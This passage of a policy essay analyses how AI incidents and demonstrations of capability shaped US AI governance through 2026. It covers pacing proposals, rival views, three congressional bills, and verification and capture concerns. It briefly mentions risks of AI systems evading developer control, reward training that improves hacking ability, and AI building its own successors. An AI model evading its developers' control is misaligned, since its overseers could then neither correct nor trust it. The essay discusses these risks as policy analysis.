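Legislators responded faster than they had in the other two cases. California passed a law on companion chatbots less than a year after Garcia sued. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, at least every three hours, to remind users they know are children to take a break. Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025 but vetoed a stricter bill that could have kept many of these chatbots away from children. He had taken the same approach to frontier models, accepting new duties but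 rejecting the bill most likely to keep a product off the market.

### Capability and harm

These cases suggest the hypothesis that a display of capability that doesn't fit existing regulatory categories changes policy more than a harm that does. ChatGPT and the three harms above support it reasonably well. ChatGPT's release added pressure for rules on general-purpose models, whatever their use, while the harms led mainly to rules for particular users or products.

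*Is technology governance changing*, a study of how AI reached the US policy agenda, found that public attention to AI predicted policymakers' attention to it when people discussed AI in general or its role in economic innovation. Public attention to AI's social and ethical implications did not have this effect. A surprising new product may therefore reach politicians more easily than a discriminatory one, although the study measured policymakers' attention and not the laws they passed.

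But ChatGPT differed from the three harms in two ways, because it was a display of capability and it also did not fit an existing category. Other events help to separate the effects of these two differences.

| | Fitted the existing approach | Broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly a display of capability | DeepSeek, Mythos | ChatGPT |
| Mainly a harm | Uber, Dutch benefits, chatbot suits | The 2026 testing incidents |

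Whether an event fit existing categories does not seem to have determined how much it changed American policy, at least by December. Mythos led to binding export controls, even though federal policy had largely anticipated it. The testing incidents, which did not fit existing categories, led only to a voluntary accord.

Capability alone doesn't explain the pattern either. DeepSeek's model mostly reinforced a policy Trump had already chosen. The testing incidents both caused harm and showed what models could do, so their place in the table is debatable.

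How officials interpreted Mythos seems to have mattered a good deal. Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) describes days of round-the-clock alarm among senior officials, though its sources were anonymous. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026) quotes someone from the national security world as saying, "No one cared about AI until Mythos." These accounts suggest that security officials saw the model as evidence of a threat they already knew how to think about.

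Others saw the response as politically motivated. In the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer, a fellow at the libertarian think tank, said the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". Constantin reported in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026) that AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation now considered his improvised controls worse than anything Biden had proposed. The controls ended within weeks, which fits Chatham House's point that reforms last only if enough people have an incentive to keep them.

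Hall's orders of change don't support the hypothesis either. Binding second-order changes followed both ChatGPT and the chatbot lawsuits within a year. The new rules differed in how much they covered, so the hypothesis is more convincing as a claim about the breadth of new rules than as one about paradigm shifts.

Events that each fit an existing approach can together help to discredit it, as road deaths did in the United States. *Risky Artificial Intelligence* (Lupo, 2023) describes how American road safety policy once concentrated on preventing collisions, through better roads, better education and stricter rules for drivers. By 1966, about 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads. Those deaths contributed to a new approach, which accepted that some crashes would happen and expected manufacturers to make them survivable, with seat belts and later airbags. This moved responsibility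 from drivers towards carmakers.

Whether people can blame a particular person or organization may matter more. Prosecutors could charge the Uber operator, Dutch politicians could blame the tax authority, and parents could sue a chatbot company. In each case, a narrow remedy seemed to match the fault. Federal officials likewise blamed the companies for the testing incidents. ChatGPT exposed a gap in the law, but legislators had no culprit to blame. This explanation fits several of the cases, but it comes from those same cases, so testing it would require new ones.

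### Few cases and overlapping causes

Nine events are too few for a statistical test, especially with so many possible causes. Almost all nine are well known because officials, journalists or scholars thought they mattered. That makes it easy to overestimate how often an event changes policy.

Cuthbertson (2025), in *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety*, reported that dangerous AI incidents reached record levels in 2024 while regulation lagged. Most incidents evidently pass without visible effect on policy. A fairer test would draw incidents at random from a database and check what governments did. But the three public databases that Lupo examined all relied on media coverage, so the sample would still omit harms that no journalist noticed.

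The effects of one event are also hard to separate from those of the next. ChatGPT appeared while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, and the open letters about dangerous AI followed a few months later. The testing incidents began only weeks after the export controls on Anthropic ended, and officials may have responded to the incidents more gently because the controls had been so controversial.

The one-year limit also affects the results. EU negotiators agreed on their rules for general-purpose models on 8 December 2023, eight days too late to count for ChatGPT. ChatGPT is classed as leading to second-order change because of steps such as the US executive order and Britain's AI Safety Institute. Under Birkland's two-year limit, the EU's rules would count, but so would the Dutch algorithm register, and the gap between ChatGPT and the Dutch case would look smaller. Less than a year has passed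 since Mythos and the testing incidents.

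## What a further shift would need

The events of 2026 gave American officials reasons to act, but they had no worked-out policy to put into effect. Under Hall's theory, another crisis would not be enough to change that. A third-order change would probably need a coherent alternative, a body whose judgement people accept, politicians who compete over the issue, public support, and routines that survive a change of government. By early December 2026 the alternative was taking shape, but hardly any lasting routines existed.

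### Pacing as the alternative

The main candidate is pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow so that safeguards can keep up. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability.

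Under a frontier safety framework, a developer can move as fast as it likes until a model reaches a threshold. Supporters of pacing see the speed itself as a danger, because people may not understand one model before it helps to build the next. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, published in June, that its engineers on average shipped eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. It warned that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control. The amount of code is a crude measure of research progress, but the increase suggests that AI already does much of the work.

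Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made the most detailed proposal from inside the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says an AI safety law should have at least five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, "speed limits" on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still thinks a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

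The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the next one. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each model with the help of the previous one, completing about three models a year. A 14-day wait before using each new model would reduce that to 2.7, and a 90-day wait to 1.7. The real effect would be smaller, because the company could keep working with its older model during the wait.

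On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different tool. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web, they said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The yardstick they suggested, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

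**perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)**

Each *p* is the probability the model gave to the word, or part of a word, that actually came next. If a model gave the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, meaning the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

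Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last point seems especially important because training with rewards can make a model better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous model. OpenAI partly paused this kind of training in August.

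Pacing therefore has a goal and several possible instruments, but no agreed measure of speed. Even an agreed measure can be hard to control, as Thatcher's missed money supply targets showed. Supporters of slower development also disagree about how far to go. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Pacing is more developed than anything officials had in June, but a government adopting it now would still have to decide what to limit.

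### Two rivals

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that drastic intervention was unnecessary and could do harm. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because a new capability has little effect until companies build products with it and other organisations change how they work. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Fields where mistakes are dangerous usually adopt new technology slowly, which gives people time to notice problems.

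Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, meaning the ability to limit harm and recover from it. They would improve defences where attacks happen, for example by using AI to find and fix software flaws, and would support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They object to keeping powerful AI in a few hands because doing so concentrates power and creates single points of failure. Since nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, they also prefer policies that would help whether or not the worst fears are right.

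The testing incidents of 2026 are a problem for this view because they happened during development, and slow adoption elsewhere could not have prevented them. Narayanan and Kapoor's supporters could reply that isolating test systems better is ordinary engineering, and that OpenAI's main changes after the incidents were of this kind. The response to Mythos also gives them some support, since the June order offers operators of critical infrastructure early access, which is a resilience policy.

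The other rival view puts national advantage first. Its supporters argue that advanced AI brings economic and military power, and that American rules slow down only American companies. They worry that if a less careful country took the lead, the United States would lose influence over how AI is built and used. This view is already close to federal policy, so it has officials behind it, export controls, and a clear ranking of goals. Amodei partly agrees, since he also wants democracies to stay ahead.

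This approach can include some safety rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), from the newsletter Transformer, summarises an article in which the Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran recommends that his party answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast. A safeguard that takes little time fits easily into a policy of national advantage. Safeguards conflict with that policy when making a model safe takes months and a Chinese competitor is close behind.

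### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress proposed AI safety legislation several times in 2026, but none of it became law. In July, Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft Great American AI Act the best federal proposal yet on frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the draft's core as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft appeared. The bill would have set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

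Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that passed committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but that it too would override state laws. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, already considered it essentially too late to act before the midterm elections.

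By early December there were three main proposals. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have frontier models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. The comparison below comes from Hashim and colleagues.

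| | SAFE AI | MONITOR | FRONTIER, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican | A Democrat | A Democrat |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Control over release | The commerce secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Developers need approval before release | The government can block dangerous models |
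| Approach to standards | Models must meet government safety standards | A licensing system | No binding federal safety standards |
| Direct limits on the pace of development | Yes | No | No |

The MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's de facto licensing into law. This would address the complaint that the present system lacks a statute, though some critics oppose any licensing. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supported the original version, said in a release carried by Capitol Releases that lawmakers should not write perfect rules and freeze them. He wanted a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world results.

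None of the three would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Another explanation is that the sponsors have changed, in which case Republicans may not have changed their minds about state laws. Obernolte, who led the July bill with its uniform standards, is not formally a sponsor of the revision, although Trahan says they are still talking.

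### The SAFE AI Act and Hall's three orders

The SAFE AI Act is the best candidate for a third-order change. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, set civil penalties and create emergency powers for "serious and immediate danger". Hashim and colleagues add that developers would be liable when their models' unintended actions harm others.

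The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would get the most unusual power. It could make companies stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", limit what goes into developing a model, and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

| | Federal policy in early December 2026 | If the SAFE AI Act became law | Did it change? |
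|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | Up to 30 days for a voluntary review | Standards and limits that the regulator enforces | Yes |
| Instruments | Voluntary review and accord, plus existing export law | Government testers, power to block models, liability and limits on growth | Yes |
| Ranking of goals | AI dominance first, with security second | Officials may limit growth but don't have to | Not yet known |

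Passing the bill would therefore be at least a second-order change. It would not be enough for a third-order change, because most of the new powers are optional. The emergency power is also weak evidence of new goals, since the June controls on Anthropic left the aim of dominance in place.

A limit on how much a company's models could improve each year would be a better test, because officials could apply it before anyone had shown that a particular model was dangerous. Suppose a company reached CAISI's limit in September with a more profitable model nearly ready. If CAISI made it wait until January while a Chinese competitor caught up, safety would have taken priority over competitiveness. If CAISI raised the limit in October, competitiveness would still come first, despite the new law.

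### Who would have authority

American AI policy has no dominant institution comparable to the British Treasury of the 1970s that could lose or inherit authority. The NSA, CAISI and the Super Intelligence Force share responsibility within the government, and the companies still make most decisions about training.

All three bills would give the leading role to the Commerce Department. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on an earlier proposal, warns that a requirement to test models before release would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. The agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute also points out that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. This supports the SAFE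 AI Act's approach if CAISI can hire people AI companies also want.

Private evaluators have more experience but depend on the companies for access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) objected that safety claims still relied entirely on evaluations that companies had produced themselves or bought from assessors they had chosen. Anthropic and OpenAI also chose their embedded evaluators.

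There is even less authority at the international level. On 30 November, Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says he wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on the subject.

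The compact would go slightly further than the Bletchley declaration by including independent checks, but the proposal specifies no inspector or penalty. Business Quarter reported that Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. If negotiations take years, the compact could become a reason to delay binding rules in Britain. But it could also prepare the kind of institutional route that Chatham House recommends having ready before a crisis.

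### Elections and public opinion

Hashim and colleagues note that Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. Sanders, who campaigns for strict limits on AI, told CNN that AI had become a major campaign issue across the country in the midterms. No published evidence shows that AI decided the result, and voters may have chosen Democrats because of prices, immigration or Trump.

The result does change who can schedule votes and hearings. The Senate Commerce Committee handles much of technology policy, and Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, would be next in line to lead it. In October she proposed six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms from AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of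 both chambers, so supporters need either his agreement or the votes of many Republicans besides Maloy.

In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). This cooperation between the parties may help to pass a law, but Hall's theory predicts something slightly different, as when Thatcher's party took up an alternative and used it against its opponents. If both parties promise "guardrails" without defining them, voters can't choose between different rankings of goals.

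Polls have the same weakness. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. More than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. But someone who supports "guardrails" might mean a warning on a chatbot or a ban on a new model. The poll figures also don't show what people would give up for safety, or whether the issue would change their vote.

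Transformer's own poll addresses the question more directly, since it found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. But they may answer differently once opponents tell them that a slowdown would help China or eliminate jobs. The companies and their critics will also spend heavily to persuade them. In the same series on the 2028 election, Irwin expects AI campaign spending to far exceed that of the midterms.

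Public support is the easiest condition to document and the hardest to interpret. It seems strong enough to make a safety law popular, but nobody has shown that it would last if the law required real sacrifices.

### Rules that outlast a government

The June order and the accord are not backed by statute, so a hostile president could drop both. The EU, California and New York have statutes, but none limits the pace of development.

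The bills in Congress will expire if they do not pass before the present Congress ends in early January. Their sponsors would then have to introduce them again, although they could reuse the text.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Trump signed the bill on 1 July 2027, they would begin on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before the next president took office. That president would appoint the officials who decide how to use the new powers.

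Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast. At Kembery's central rate, the computation needed for a given level of performance would fall by more than three quarters over those 18 months. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared the relationship between AI and politics to the hobbits' attempt to rouse Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day just to say hello.

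Supporters of the delay could reply that a regulator has to hire evaluators and write standards before it can enforce them, as the EU found with its high-risk rules. The emergency powers would also cover the worst cases in the meantime. But those powers are meant for immediate danger, so for the first 18 months the government would have little control over gradual growth in capabilities, which is the problem pacing is supposed to solve. Congress could shorten the wait by introducing reporting and limits on automated research first and the detailed standards later.

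### Capture, China and verification

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Leading developers can afford evaluators and lawyers, and rules that slow everyone down might protect the companies already ahead. Scientific American noted that Anthropic's warnings in June came days after it had confidentially filed to go public, and not long after a funding round valued it at close to $1 trillion. Sceptics could see the warnings as business strategy.

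There is better evidence for this concern in a draft bill that Anthropic offered to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes its main terms:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.
- The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control.
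- Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.
- The law would override some state laws.

The known harm from the break-ins of summer 2026 would probably not have met this standard, though officials could have argued that the models posed a greater risk. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft reflected sensible policies that the company had openly supported since June.

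Companies are not the only ones asking for a law. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups in a letter to the Senate. They wanted the government to set binding standards because they did not trust the companies to do so, and they wanted states to keep the right to go further. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, similarly argued for independent monitors and said that Congress had already failed to regulate social media. The SAFE AI Act is closer to these demands than to Anthropic's draft. Capture seems a good reason to check who pays the testers and who can overrule a company, but it doesn't show that the case for pacing is wrong.

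The objection about China is harder to answer. If American developers slow down and Chinese developers don't, the United States gives up some of its lead and the world may be no safer. Lifland and colleagues reply that slower American development would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and weaker models and algorithms to steal. They suggest starting with domestic rules and then trying to extend them internationally.

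This is a reasonable argument for a limited slowdown while the United States is ahead. It weakens as Chinese developers make more progress on their own, and it gives China no reason to stop once it catches up. Amodei therefore combines domestic pacing with export controls and talks with China. He praises the White House for taking steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline is useful in an emergency, but neither country could use it to check how quickly the other was training models.

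Verification is difficult even inside one country. A regulator that limits growth has to know about unreleased models, because they help build the next generation. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Evaluators inside the companies could check these disclosures.

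The measurements would still be uncertain, as Anthropic's borderline result on automated research in August showed. A regulator with power to stop the work would face much more pressure over a result that close. It could use several measures, or limit inputs that are easier to count, such as computing power. The SAFE AI Act would allow such limits, but a company with better algorithms could still make rapid progress within them. For rival countries, even counting each other's computers would require access that neither government has agreed to give.

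### Signs to watch

The most useful signs that pacing had become the dominant view would be decisions that visibly give up something else for safety. A new law would not be enough by itself, because supporters of resilience could welcome a law that required incident reports and outside testing, and supporters of national advantage could accept one that required a quick security review.

| When | What would suggest a shift | What would suggest failure |
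|---|---|---|
| From January 2027 | Sponsors reintroduce the SAFE AI Act with its limits on growth, and more Republicans join | Congress keeps the reporting duties but drops the limits |
| Mid-February 2027 | The Super Intelligence Force recommends binding rules and names a regulator | It leaves standards and enforcement to the industry |
| During 2027 | The United States and China accept independent checks under the Manchester Compact | Countries sign general principles, or the United States declines to sign |
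| The next federal budgets | CAISI gets enough money and staff to test every frontier model | Companies keep choosing and paying their own evaluators |
| When a developer reaches a limit | Officials hold back a profitable model for months, under published rules | They raise the limit or grant an exception |
| When a Chinese model catches up | The limits stay in force, or both countries agree on new ones | The president suspends them to protect America's lead |
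| From January 2029 | The next president keeps the rules and the people who enforce them | The next president revokes the rules or stops enforcing them |

If a Chinese model caught up, an American president would be in roughly the position of Heath in 1972 and Thatcher in 1980, under heavy pressure to return to the old priorities. To keep the limits, the president would need a theory of why losing some of the lead was the lesser danger, and enough supporters in Congress and the agencies who believed it.
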